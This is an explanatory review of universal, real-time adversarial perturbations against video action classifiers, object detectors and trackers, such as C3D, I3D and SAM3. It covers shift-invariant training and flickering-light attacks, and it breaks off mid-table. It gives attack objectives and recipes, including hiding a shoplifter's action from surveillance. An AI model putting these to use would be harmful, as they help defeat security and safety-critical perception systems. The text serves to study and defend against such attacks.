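# Universal and Real-Time Adversarial Perturbations for Live Video Streams

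## What makes live video harder to attack than a recording?

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a machine-learning model's input, computed to make the model give a wrong answer. In video, it is often a pattern added to the pixels of each frame, faint enough that a viewer may not notice it. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the idea from spam filters in 2004 to image classifiers in 2013, and then to speech, text and video. Video classifiers, which identify the action in footage, became a target around 2018.

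Many of these classifiers work on live streams. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2018) lists security cameras, self-driving cars and fall detection in homes for the elderly among their uses. An attacker working on a recording has every frame and no deadline. On a live stream, the attacker has to start before the frames exist, each frame passes in a few hundredths of a second, and the attacker does not know where the system will cut the stream into pieces.

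### The basic terms

Here x is a clip (a run of consecutive frames, in effect a large grid of numbers), δ is the perturbation, and x + δ is what the model receives. *FeatureFool* (2025), which presents an attack on video models, writes the usual limit as ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, which means that no pixel value may change by more than ε, the perturbation budget. Li and colleagues use a budget of 10, so on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a pixel with the value 120 can end up anywhere between 110 and 130.

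Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020) measure the change differently in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*. They shift the colour of whole frames and report the average size of the shift as a percentage of the full pixel range. An average of 1% is about 2.5 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, but single frames can change by much more, so the figure is not directly comparable with a budget of 10.

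In a white-box attack, as NIST defines it, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. For example, the attacker might have a copy of the exact network behind the camera. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals but may be able to submit videos and see the resulting labels. Both Li and colleagues and Pony and colleagues assume white-box access. NIST calls this assumption very strong but defends it as a way to test against the worst case. A high white-box score therefore shows that a fooling pattern exists, but not whether an outsider could find it.

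An attacker without such access can compute the perturbation on a surrogate, a model that stands in for the target. For example, the attacker could use a downloaded network in place of one that a security firm keeps private. If the perturbation also causes errors in the private network, it has transferred.

The fooling ratio is the share of test videos whose label becomes wrong under the perturbation. If 150 out of 200 videos get a wrong label, it is 75%. Pony and colleagues first removed the videos that the model misclassified even without the perturbation, because those errors would inflate the ratio. Many papers call this ratio the attack success rate. Li and colleagues do too, but they also use that name for the share of *other* videos that the model still labels correctly, because their attacker wants to hide one chosen action without affecting the rest. Readers comparing numbers across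 papers therefore need to check which quantity is meant.

### How a model classifies a stream

A classifier that takes a fixed number of frames cannot process an endless stream all at once, so the system uses a sliding window to cut the stream into clips. The window is w frames long and moves forward r frames between predictions, so the clips start at frames s, s + r, s + 2r, and so on. The model gives each clip one score per class. Over time, the scores for each class form a curve, which the system smooths to remove noise before identifying the current action.

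Li and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants to hide an action needs the true class to score low in each window. Lowering the score for a single clip achieves little. Suppose the system averages five predictions, and "biking" scores 0.9 in four of them. If a perturbation pushes the fifth score down to 0.1, the average is still 0.74. The scores for a clip add up to 1, so no other class can average more than 0.26, and the system still reports "biking".

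Systems that detect unusual events have a similar output, but with a single anomaly score instead of class scores. *Weakly-Supervised Spatiotemporal Anomaly Detection* (2026) plots examples in which the score stays near zero during ordinary footage and rises during the event.

The first of two running examples is C3D, a classifier that Tran, Bourdev and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks*. It takes 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels, about half a second of video at 30 frames a second. Each filter covers 3 by 3 pixels across three frames, so it responds to motion as well as appearance. To describe a longer video, Tran and colleagues cut it into 16-frame clips that overlapped by eight frames and averaged the network's internal features over the clips. In the notation above, w is 16 and r is 8.

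In *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?*, Carreira and Zisserman (2017) built the other model, I3D, by "inflating" an image classifier. They gave each flat filter a time dimension by repeating its weights N times and dividing them by N, so a video of one unchanging picture produces the same response as the picture itself. They trained I3D on 64-frame snippets, but Pony and colleagues attacked a configuration that takes 90 frames of 224 by 224 pixels, which is three seconds at 30 frames a second. With three colour values per pixel, a C3D clip holds about 600,000 numbers and this I3D clip about 13.5 million, and an attacker with full control of the pixels can change all of them.

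C3D and I3D are research models of the 2010s. *FeatureFool* still includes them among its possible targets, along with video-language models, which take in frames and answer in text. *Across Viewpoints and Time* (2026) uses newer video models such as V-JEPA 2 and 2.1. Many of the basic findings about live attacks still come from C3D and I3D, so their numbers describe those networks.

The test footage comes largely from a few public collections:

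- UCF101, from Soomro, Zamir and Shah (2012), in *UCF101*, has over 13,000 user-uploaded clips of 101 human actions.
- Kinetics-400, which *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (2017) describes, has 400 human actions with at least 400 YouTube clips of each.
- Jester, from Materzynska, Berger and colleagues, in *The Jester Dataset*, has 148,092 three-second clips of people in front of a camera, most of them making hand gestures that a single frame often cannot identify.
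- UCF-Crime, from Sultani, Chen and Shah (2018), in *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos*, has 1,900 untrimmed surveillance videos, 128 hours in all, with 13 kinds of anomaly such as burglary and road accidents.

Only UCF-Crime closely resembles footage from a fixed security camera. The other three datasets consist of short clips, each chosen to show one action, so researchers have to simulate a stream when they use them.

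### Three constraints on a live attack

Attacking a recording is an ordinary optimisation problem. The attacker takes the whole clip and its true label, defines a loss that falls as the model's score for that label falls, and searches for the δ within the budget that makes the loss smallest. A standard method, projected gradient descent, calculates how the loss depends on each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, trims any change that exceeds ε, and repeats as many times as the attacker wants.

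Pony and colleagues solved a problem of this kind separately for each of hundreds of Kinetics videos, penalizing large or abrupt changes instead of setting a fixed limit. Every perturbation fooled I3D, and the average change was 1.0% of the pixel range. Each perturbation applied a single colour shift per frame, so they could adjust only 270 numbers (three for each of 90 frames), compared with 13.5 million for an unrestricted attacker.

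Live video is harder to attack because the attacker doesn't have the complete clip while there is still time to alter it. To optimise over a full C3D clip, the attacker must wait for its sixteenth frame, and by then the other fifteen have passed. *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes this constraint for streaming input in general. The attacker can observe only past data and alter only future data, while the model's decision depends on all of the data. *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (2023) uses a milder constraint, in which the attacker sees the newest input before altering it but cannot go back to change earlier inputs.

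Under either rule, an altered frame stays altered. With a 16-frame window, it enters two predictions at a stride of 8 and sixteen at a stride of 1. The attacker has to find a change that works for all of them, but the overlap also helps the attacker, because one altered frame keeps disturbing the model for as long as it stays in the window. The 2023 experiments are consistent with this, since models with shorter windows were more robust. However, those experiments tested keyword recognition and human activity recognition from small numerical inputs, so the result is only suggestive for video.

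Not knowing the future also makes an attack harder to hide. Li and colleagues give the example of a shoplifter who wants one action to go unrecognised. Because no one knows in advance when the camera will capture that action, the perturbation has to run on every frame, and it may also cause the system to mislabel what innocent customers are doing. An operator would become suspicious if many people in the shop suddenly seemed to be performing rare actions.

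Time is the next constraint. At 30 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds, so an attack that computes a separate perturbation for each frame has to finish within that interval. If it needs 20 rounds of optimisation, each round has less than two milliseconds for a forward and a backward pass through a network. *ROOM* (2022), a study of attacks under real-time constraints, judges such iterative methods too slow to launch against real-time systems. Faster hardware may make them more practical, but the attacker still can't see frames that have yet to arrive.

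Attackers usually avoid both problems by computing a universal perturbation beforehand and adding it to the video. This is one fixed pattern, like those Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found for still images in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016). It may have to be much stronger than a pattern made for a single video. When Pony and colleagues made a single flicker for all videos, the average change rose from 1.0% to 15.5% of the pixel range, and the flicker fooled I3D on 93% of the videos.

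A perturbation computed in advance still has to line up with the model's clips. A white-box attacker can know the window length w and the stride r, but not the starting frame s, which depends on when the system began to cut the stream. A 16-frame perturbation can line up with a C3D clip in 16 ways, and an ordinary perturbation is computed for only one of them. When the stride is shorter than the window, no alignment stays correct for long because the clips overlap. At a stride of 8, for example, the twelfth frame of one clip is also the fourth frame of the next. The loss of attack success caused by misalignment is called the boundary effect.

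### Three routes to the model

How much each constraint matters depends on where the attacker adds the perturbation. In a digital attack, the attacker changes pixel values after the camera has recorded them. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who can already add perturbations to the stream. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026) similarly assumes unauthorised access to the video before it reaches the perception software. Real attackers may not be able to get this access.

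The digital route offers the finest control, down to single pixels, and lets the attacker look at the current frame before it passes. The object-removal attack depends on this access. A detection model finds the target in every frame and draws a box around it, which the later stages use, so the attack is useful only if the detector keeps pace with the stream. An attacker who adds a precomputed pattern avoids this time limit but has to deal with the clip boundaries.

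A physical attack changes what the camera films, not the feed itself, for example by putting an object in the scene. NIST's examples are printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition and black and white stickers that mislead a road-sign classifier. For video, *Across Viewpoints and Time* optimises one circular texture and tests it on held-out clips in which the object and camera move along new paths. Because the texture never changes, it doesn't have to be computed in time for each frame or lined up with the start of the clip. But it fills only part of the picture, and it has to work despite changes in distance, angle and lighting and the limits of the camera.

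The attacker's remaining option is to change the light on the scene. Pony and colleagues limited their attack to one colour shift per frame because a smart LED bulb can produce something close to that. The light can reach much of the scene at once, and the attacker needs no access to the feed. However, the attacker can't control spatial detail and can only vary the colour over time, so not knowing when the classifier's clip starts matters a great deal. The bulb has no connection to the classifier, and Pony and colleagues note that the two can rarely be synchronised frame by frame in real-world use.

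## How can one perturbation fool video that has not been filmed yet?

An attacker who prepares a pattern in advance needs it to work on frames that have not been filmed yet. The first good evidence that this is possible came from still images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for a single faint pattern that would change a classifier's label for most photographs, building it up one image at a time.

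Their algorithm starts with a blank pattern and adds it to the first training image. If the label stays the same, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that pushes the image across the decision boundary, the surface in input space where two labels score equally. It adds that change to the pattern, trims the result back to the budget and moves on to the next image. After several passes through the training set, the pattern changes the labels of most images.

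The researchers used 10,000 training images and a budget of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. For CaffeNet, an image classifier of the time, the pattern changed the labels of 93.1% of the training images and 93.3% of 50,000 images not used in training. For ResNet-152, a much deeper network, it changed 85.4% and 84.0%. (These figures count every changed label, even where the original label was wrong, so they differ slightly from the fooling ratio defined earlier.) The patterns worked about as well on new images as on the training images, which is the important result for live video. Even with a training set of 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, the pattern for another network, GoogLeNet, changed over 30% of the labels of new images.

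### A toy example with a linear score

A very simple classifier shows how a pattern can work on any input. Suppose a model multiplies each value in a clip x by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It reports "biking" if the total is positive:

s(x) = w·x + b

Adding a perturbation δ gives

s(x + δ) = s(x) + w·δ

The last term does not contain x, so δ shifts the score of every clip by the same amount. To lower the score as far as the budget ε allows, the attacker subtracts ε from each value with a positive weight and adds ε to each value with a negative weight. The score then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

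A C3D clip has 16 × 112 × 112 × 3 = 602,112 values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the budget is 10/255 and the mean absolute weight is 0.0001, the shift is

602,112 × 0.0001 × 10/255 ≈ 2.4

This estimate ignores pixels that are already too dark or too bright to move the full distance. Each value contributes only about 0.000004, but they all add up in the same direction. With random noise of the same strength, most of the contributions cancel. If all the weights are the same size, the typical shift from noise is about 0.003, nearly 800 times smaller than the shift from the perturbation.

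A clip that scores 1.5 for "biking" therefore loses its label, while a clip that scores 5 keeps it. Clips that were already negative stay negative. In the follow-up paper *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) point out that one fixed vector can fool only half the inputs of a linear classifier with two equally common classes. More classes help the attacker. If a pattern pushes every clip into the same one of 101 classes, only the clips already in that class keep their label. Something similar happened in the original experiments on GoogLeNet, where the pattern moved most images into a few dominant labels.

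### What deep networks share across inputs

In a deep network, the size and direction of a pixel's effect on the score depend on the rest of the input, so a change that lowers the score of one clip may raise the score of another. A universal perturbation can exist only if the network is sensitive to some of the same changes in pixel values across many different inputs.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this by computing the smallest fooling perturbation for each of many images. Such a perturbation meets the decision boundary at a right angle, so its direction shows which way the nearest piece of boundary faces. Most of these perturbations lay close to a subspace with few dimensions, whereas they would have spread over the whole input space if the boundary faced a different way near each image. A random vector drawn from a 100-dimensional version of this subspace fooled CaffeNet on 38%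 of new images when added to them, compared with 10% for a random vector of the same length from the whole space and 85% for the pattern from the researchers' algorithm.

Some of the gap between 38% and 85% is unsurprising, because the algorithm searches for a good direction and a random draw does not. But the follow-up paper found a deeper problem, which is that the explanation predicts perturbations too large to account for the small ones that fool deep networks in practice. If boundaries are flat near each image and their perpendiculars lie in m dimensions, then a universal perturbation exists whose length is on the order of √m times the distance to the boundary. For a linear classifier with 101 classes, m is at most 100, but for deep networks it is typically larger than the number of classes.

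The paper explains this by the curvature of the decision boundary. A person near the wall of a round room who walks parallel to the nearest stretch of wall soon reaches it, but in a straight corridor they never would. Similarly, if the boundary curves around many images along the same directions, a small step in one of those directions takes most of the images across. With the distance to the boundary set to 1, the paper proves that a step of roughly 1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ is enough, where κ measures the curvature and m is now the number of dimensions in the shared curved subspace, so the pattern can be smaller when the boundary curves more sharply.

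Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this with LeNet on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. They used only 100 images to estimate the directions in which the boundary curved most on average. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by those directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of unseen images. The original algorithm needed at least 2,000 training images to do about as well. Vectors from the subspace spanned by perpendiculars to the boundary did worse. This is fairly direct evidence against the flat explanation, though LeNet is a small network.

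Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, started from the same curvature calculation but examined how the curved directions affect the class scores. They found that each direction was tied to a class. One of them, which looks like mild diamond-shaped striping, made the network classify a deer, and most other images, as a frog. Other directions moved images out of a class.

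As in the toy linear model, moving along one of these directions had nearly the same effect regardless of the rest of the image. But the frog score rose whether the researchers added the pattern or subtracted it, whereas a linear score would rise in one case and fall in the other.

The 2017 paper suggests defending networks by training them to suppress the shared curved directions, but Jetley and colleagues argue that this must reduce accuracy, because the network uses the same directions to tell classes apart. An experiment in the original 2016 paper gives some support to their more pessimistic view. After the researchers retrained the VGG-F network on perturbed images, a newly computed pattern fooled it on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%. After a second round of retraining, the figure rose to 80.0%. Accuracy on clean images also fell slightly, which the researchers attributed to overfitting.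 One network can't settle the question, but the result suggests that blocking some patterns leaves many others.

Other methods of building universal perturbations also suggest that the weakness comes more from the network than from the training images. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, describes a method that needs only a few images because it uses the way the network's internal features respond to small changes in the input. Another method uses no image data. However, all of this geometric evidence comes from still-image classifiers. For video networks, the main evidence for universality is that the attacks succeed.

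### Averaging over videos and conditions

An attack on a single recording minimises the loss described earlier, here written L, for one clip. The universal version minimises the average loss over N training clips xᵢ with true labels yᵢ, using the same δ for all of them:

minimise over δ: (1/N) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here f is the model. The attacker hopes that a low average on the training clips means a low average on future ones. That is reasonable if the future footage resembles the training footage, but a low average doesn't guarantee success on any particular clip, or on footage from a camera whose view looks nothing like the training set.

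The formula also assumes that the pattern reaches the model exactly as the attacker computed it. In practice it may arrive dimmer, slightly rotated or at the wrong moment. In the toy example, a pattern at half strength shifts the score by 1.2 instead of 2.4. Moving the pattern sideways by one pixel could weaken the attack much more, because each change would then be multiplied by the neighbouring pixel's weight.

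The general remedy is to average over these conditions as well, a recipe known as expectation over transformations. The attacker chooses a set of possible transformations t, such as rotations or changes of contrast, and minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ E[L(f(xᵢ + t(δ)), yᵢ)]

where E is the average over random draws of t. In training, the attacker draws a few transformations at each step and improves δ under those. When the camera films the pattern as part of the scene, t applies to the whole picture, so the input becomes t(xᵢ + δ). The attacker pays for this flexibility: a pattern that has to work under many conditions can't beat the best possible pattern for any one of them.

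In *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Xu and Singh (2022) built patterns of this kind for images and tested them under common transformations, such as rotation and contrast changes. Their patterns were up to 23% more robust than the best earlier ones. Their algorithm also uses probabilistic bounds on robustness, which helps because a pattern that does well on average can still almost never work under a particular condition.

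The attacker can also vary the model when computing the perturbation. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* that a perturbation computed against one fixed set of network parameters is less effective than it could be, so they optimise it over changing pairs of models and data.

### A generator trained against C3D

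In *Stealthy Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (2019), Li, Neupane and colleagues published an expanded version of their 2018 attack on live video. They trained a second network, a generator, to produce the pattern's 602,112 values instead of adjusting them directly. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) had already used this approach for images.

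The generator expands 100 random numbers, z, through five layers into a 16-frame pattern, G(z). The last layer keeps every value between −1 and 1, and these values are multiplied by 10, so the pattern changes no pixel value by more than 10. During training, the pattern is added to a clip, the result is fed to C3D, and C3D's scores are used to correct the generator. This resembles a generative adversarial network, in which a generator and a discriminator train against each other, but here C3D's parameters stay fixed and only the generator changes.

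For each clip, the loss is

−log[1 − Q(x + G(z))]

where Q is the probability that C3D gives to the true class. If Q is 0.9, the loss is about 2.3. If the pattern pushes Q down to 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.1. Training lowers the sum over all the clips. It took place on 16 graphics cards, but once it is over the attacker only has to add stored numbers to each new frame, which solves the problem of the 33-millisecond deadline.

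To avoid the suspicion described in the shoplifter example, Li and colleagues split the training clips into a target class T, which the attacker wants to hide, and all other clips, S. Their "dual-purpose" loss has a part for each:

λ Σ over T of −log[1 − Q(x + G(z))] + Σ over S of −log Q(x + G(z))

The first part rewards wrong answers on the target class, and the second rewards correct answers on everything else. The weight λ balances the two, and an attacker who cares more about staying unnoticed would choose a smaller value. The default is 1.

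For the main test on UCF101, the target class was "apply lipstick". The other 100 classes had about 100 times as many training clips, so the researchers discarded nine out of ten of those and filled half of each training batch with lipstick clips. The results on the test clips were:

| Perturbation | Lipstick clips misclassified | Other clips classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 91.8% |
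| Plain universal | 84.01% | 45.2% |
| Dual-purpose universal | 84.49% | 88.03% |

The plain pattern hid the target but also made more than half of C3D's other predictions wrong. For example, C3D labelled archery as "swing" and biking as "golf swing". The dual-purpose pattern hid the target just as well and caused far fewer other errors. Jetley and colleagues found class-specific directions in image networks, which may explain the difference. If some directions lead out of one class and barely affect the others, an attacker can use them to hide that class alone. Neither study checked whether C3D has such directions.

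The dual-purpose pattern still lowers accuracy on the other classes, but the two versions of the study imply different drops. The 2019 version reports that C3D is 91.8% accurate on clean clips, which makes the drop about four percentage points. The 2018 version, by Li and colleagues, reports the same attack results but a clean accuracy of 96.1%, which would make the drop about eight points. In both versions, C3D mislabels roughly one in eight of the other clips under the attack, including some it would have mislabeled anyway.

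These figures also assume that the attacker knows exactly where each clip begins. Li and colleagues dropped that assumption in two further versions, one that still works when its frame sequence starts at a different point and wraps around, and one that repeats a single frame. Their test clips were new to the generator but came from the same collection as the training clips. The experiment therefore shows that the pattern works on unseen video of the same kind, but not that it would work on an unfamiliar security camera.

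### Detectors and trackers

Many surveillance systems need to find people and objects as well as recognize actions. In *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences*, Jacob, Shao and Kasneci (2025) attacked Mask R-CNN, a detector that outlines each object and draws a box around it. They added the same pattern to every frame to make the boxes disappear. Mask R-CNN processes one frame at a time, so clip boundaries don't matter.

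Jacob and colleagues aim for a pattern that blends into the background. Attacks that change as few pixels as possible tend to leave visible noise trailing behind moving objects. Their method instead penalises the nuclear norm of the pattern. Any grid of numbers is a sum of simple striped or checked layers, each made by multiplying one column of values by one row. The singular values measure the strength of each layer, and the nuclear norm is their sum. Penalising this sum removes the weak layers and leaves a few broad, regular ones.

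The full objective averages the detector's loss over the frames of a clip and adds the penalties:

minimise over δ: −(1/B) Σ L(f(x_b + δ), f(x_b)) + Σ over colours of (λ₁‖δ‖\* + (λ₂/2)‖δ‖F²)

B is the number of frames, ‖δ‖\* is the nuclear norm and ‖δ‖F² is the sum of the squared values. L is high when the detector's output differs from its output on the clean frame, so here the attacker tries to increase it. The penalties, rather than a fixed limit per pixel, keep the pattern small. In each of 100 rounds, the optimiser averages the gradient over all frames, updates the pattern, breaks it into layers and removes any layer whose strength is below a threshold.

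The main measure is the number of boxes under attack divided by the number on clean video. On PETS2009, a surveillance dataset with seven scenes, the ratio fell to 0.06, so about six boxes remained for every 100. The best competing method reached 0.63, with a perturbation that had a larger nuclear norm. On 15 clips from a street camera in Coldwater, Michigan, the ratio was 0.19, compared with 0.34 for the best competitor. A version that kept only the strongest layer per colour still removed more than half of the boxes on both datasets.

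These results are strong, but universal only in a limited sense. The attack optimises a pattern over the frames of a clip, and the paper describes no test on later, unseen frames. The attack also assumes a fixed camera. A pattern tuned to a fixed background may well keep working on the next hour of footage from the same camera, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

*Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (Shen, Liu and Ding, 2026) provides better evidence on unseen footage. The attack targets models that outline a chosen object and follow it through a video by comparing each new frame with stored features of the object. The researchers trained one single-frame pattern, with a budget of 10/255, on a collection called YouTube-VOS and then tested it on other collections as well. On one of these, DAVIS17, the tracking model SAM3's score fell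 from 92.2 to 8.4 out of 100 when the user had marked the object with an exact outline. The best earlier attack had left it at 55.4. On the harder MOSEv2 collection, the score fell less, from 60.3 to 24.6.

The training objective has one part that corrupts the model's memory of the first frame and another that blurs the distinction between object and background in later frames. Both were necessary. On DAVIS17, SAM3 still scored 26.2 against a pattern trained on only the first frame and 28.9 against one trained on only later frames. This fits the idea of averaging over conditions, since a pattern has to be trained on every situation in which it will be used. The combined pattern also worked when the attack began at frame 20, after the model had stored a clean memory of the object. From then on, the model's score dropped by at least half on 88.1% of the frames that it would otherwise have tracked.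 Shen and colleagues needed white-box access to compute the pattern, but not to use it.

Repeating a one-frame perturbation proved too weak in *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection* (2026), which uses universal perturbations to stop others from feeding videos of a person into a generator that imitates them. One perturbation has to protect all videos of that person, including future ones. The target is an encoder that compresses several frames together, which weakens the perturbation. The method therefore optimises a sequence of frames jointly over sliding windows.

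## What if the attacker does not know where each clip begins?

The dual-purpose pattern hid 84.49% of the lipstick clips, but only because its first frame always landed on the first frame of C3D's clip. On a live stream, the attacker plays the 16-frame pattern in a loop, and C3D's clip may start anywhere in it. If the clip starts at the sixth frame, it contains frames 6 to 16 of one copy, followed by frames 1 to 5 of the next. Training never included that order, so the pattern may fail.

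Training on more varied footage doesn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues had already included clips cut at all possible strides, but this changes only the video, and the perturbation still begins at its own frame 1. Delaying the feed briefly doesn't help either. The attacker could see an action before choosing a perturbation for it, but still wouldn't know where the clip begins.

### Why position matters

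To measure the boundary effect, Li and colleagues first used a standard attack that computes a separate perturbation for each clip. They cut the UCF101 test videos at 16 successive starting points, so that the same frame appeared at every position from 1 to 16. They then calculated the correlation between the perturbations the frame received at different positions. A correlation of 1 means two perturbations have the same pattern, and 0 means they are unrelated.

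Moving a frame by one position, from 5 to 6, reduced the average correlation between the perturbations to 0.40. The correlation was 0.39 for positions 5 and 9, and 0.17 for positions 3 and 16. These values are low, but two random patterns with this many pixels would nearly always have a correlation within 0.02 of zero. The perturbations therefore have something in common, which may be why a misaligned pattern often still works.

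Some of the difference could come from the footage, because clips with different starting points contain different neighbouring frames. Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, removed differences in footage by attacking motionless videos made of one repeated frame. The perturbations still differed clearly between positions, so position matters even when the content is identical.

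One reason is that many networks don't use all frames equally. *Just One Moment* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) perturbed a single frame of a 32-frame clip and varied which one. In the version of I3D it tested, every fourth frame (3, 7, 11 and so on up to 31) was much more vulnerable than the rest. The network's first two stages each move forward two steps at a time, so together they advance four frames at a time. The first stage reads five frames at once but relies mostly on the last, which has an average weight of 0.10, compared with 0.01 to 0.03 for the others.

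SlowFast had a similar weakness. It runs two networks in parallel, one on all 32 frames and the other on every fourth frame, and the frames that both process were the most vulnerable. A third model, ir-CSN, treats all frames evenly in its first layers, and its vulnerability varied much less from frame to frame. In models like I3D and SlowFast, the most effective frames of a misaligned pattern can fall where they have little influence.

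Li and colleagues shifted a finished perturbation and counted how often it still fooled C3D. Success fell as the offset grew, then recovered towards an offset of 15 frames, which in a 16-frame loop is the same as shifting one frame the other way. On one lipstick clip, the dual-purpose pattern worked at offsets 0, 1, 2 and 15 and failed at the other twelve.

With a stride of 8, a stream alternates between two offsets that are eight frames apart. No two of the four working offsets are eight frames apart, so if later clips behaved like this one, the pattern would fool at most every other prediction. That may not be enough, because the attacker needs the true class to score low in each window.

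### Training on every shift

The attacker can repeat the pattern in a continuous loop. Suppose the pattern has four frames, p1 p2 p3 p4. Any four consecutive frames of the loop contain each pattern frame once, in the same circular order, so a clip can receive only four versions of the pattern. For example, a clip that starts one frame before the pattern does gets p4 p1 p2 p3. For C3D there are 16 versions, and a pattern that works in all of them works for any starting frame and any stride.

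Li and colleagues write the shift as an operator called Roll, which takes the last o frames of a w-frame pattern and moves them to the front:

Roll(δ, o) = (δ_{w−o+1}, …, δ_w, δ_1, …, δ_{w−o})

With w = 4 and o = 1, this turns p1 p2 p3 p4 into p4 p1 p2 p3. With o = 0, it changes nothing. (The formula printed in the paper is off by one frame, but it produces the same set of shifts.)

During training, the generator produces a pattern, Roll shifts it, and C3D scores a training clip with the shifted pattern added. The generator is then corrected so that the pattern does better at that shift too. The new loss is the dual-purpose loss from before, summed over all shifts:

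minimise over G: Σ from o = 0 to w−1 of { λ Σ over T of −log[1 − Q(x + Roll(G(z), o))] + Σ over S of −log Q(x + Roll(G(z), o)) }

As before, T contains the clips to hide and S contains all the others. The attacker averages over transformations, which here are shifts, and there are few enough possible shifts to include every one. The result is a shift-invariant perturbation, which Li and colleagues call circular.

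They compared the circular pattern with the aligned one, trained without shifts, on one UCF101 action and two Jester gestures. The table gives the share of target clips that C3D misclassified. The figures for the aligned and circular patterns are averages over all offsets. The last column is for a pattern that repeats a single frame, so it has no offset.

| Target action | No perturbation | Aligned | Circular | Single repeated frame |
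|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Apply lipstick" (UCF101) | 4.5% | 68.26% | 84% | 87.58% |
| "Sliding hand right" (Jester) | 12.9% | 52.42% | 85.14% | 84.64% |
| "Shaking hands" (Jester) | 6.3% | 57.78% | 79.03% | 70.92% |

The aligned lipstick pattern's average includes its 84.49% at offset 0. Over the other 15 offsets it averages about 67%, so the boundary effect weakens this pattern but does not make it useless. The aligned pattern fails much more often on the two gestures, where shift training improves on it by 33 and 21 percentage points.

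Shift training has little downside. At offset 0, the circular pattern was only slightly less successful than the aligned one on lipstick clips. It also left slightly more of the other UCF101 clips correctly labelled, 87.52% on average compared with 84.19%. For "sliding hand right", Li and colleagues adjusted λ so that both versions disturbed the other gestures about equally. C3D labelled 81.03% of those gestures correctly under the circular pattern and 82.36% under the aligned one, so the circular pattern's advantage on "sliding hand right" doesn't come simply from causing more errors everywhere.

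Random shifts during training also work for flickering light, where Pony and colleagues report a fooling ratio of 83%.

A perturbation can also get this property without being trained on shifts. In *Breaking Temporal Consistency*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2023) optimised a 32-frame loop so that each perturbed frame looked different to an image classifier from the frames one and two places away. This objective depends on the relation between neighbouring frames, which shifting the loop doesn't change. The success rate stayed steady when they shifted the loop by one to eight frames, but they didn't report results for larger shifts.

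The loop also didn't need to match the length of the clip. A 32-frame loop repeated twice to fill 64-frame Kinetics clips still caused errors on models it had not been trained for. On UCF101, a two-frame loop did about as well as the full 32 frames.

### Repeating a single frame

The simplest shift-invariant pattern is a single frame added to every frame of the video, so the model receives the same perturbation wherever the clip begins. Li and colleagues trained a version of their generator that produces only this frame, which also takes a sixteenth of the storage.

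On the lipstick clips and "sliding hand right", the single frame did about as well as the circular pattern. On "shaking hands", it was eight percentage points worse. In that case it also reduced the share of other gestures that the classifier correctly labelled to 54.83%, from 89.9% on clean video, and an operator would probably notice the drop.

(Li and colleagues mix up some figures when they compare the two versions. For "shaking hands", they give 57.78% as the circular pattern's accuracy on other gestures, but they had earlier reported this number as the aligned pattern's success rate. It is therefore unclear how much less disruptive the circular pattern was.)

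Li and colleagues attribute the results to how much each action depends on motion. Many UCF101 actions are recognisable from a still picture, so a still pattern is enough to disguise them. The circular pattern for UCF101 had frames that looked much alike, although nothing in the training required this. The Jester patterns changed more over time. "Sliding hand right" is nevertheless easy to disguise because Jester has another gesture, "sliding two fingers right", with nearly the same motion. Jester has no gesture with similar motion to "shaking hands", so the attacker has to disrupt the motion itself.

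This explanation is plausible, but three target actions are too few to establish it. An experiment on Kinetics, whose videos resemble those of UCF101, offers some independent support. Hwang, Zhang and colleagues took 1,900 Kinetics videos that four models all classified correctly and replaced each with copies of one of its own frames. The models still classified between 62.3% and 69.4% of them correctly. Shuffling the frames reduced accuracy less than freezing them. Frame order mattered much more for a video of a person eating chips against an uninformative background than for one of a person riding a horse on a farm.

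Variation over time can still help an attacker when the footage depends little on motion. In the same study, Hwang and colleagues attacked each Kinetics video separately with a budget of 4. Perturbations that could vary from frame to frame left I3D 0.3% accurate, while static ones left it 17.9% accurate. For SlowFast, the figures were 2.3% and 27.5%. A static pattern is clearly weaker when the budget is small, and the larger budget of 10 in the C3D experiments may have hidden some of this difference.

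The result also depends on the model. Against the video encoder in *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection*, a single repeated frame mainly disrupted the early frames of the reconstructed video. Later frames remained recognisable, even when the researchers gave those frames more weight in training.

### Skipped and dropped frames

Shift training handles an unknown starting point, but it assumes that the model reads consecutive frames, which many systems don't do. *Just One Moment* describes how one half of SlowFast reads only every fourth frame, and *Adversarially Robust Frame Sampling with Bounded Irregularities* (2020) describes a popular cloud service that originally processed only the first frame of each second to save computing costs.

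The four-frame loop shows what can go wrong:

| Frames the model reads | Pattern frames in the clip | Covered by shift training? |
|---|---|---|
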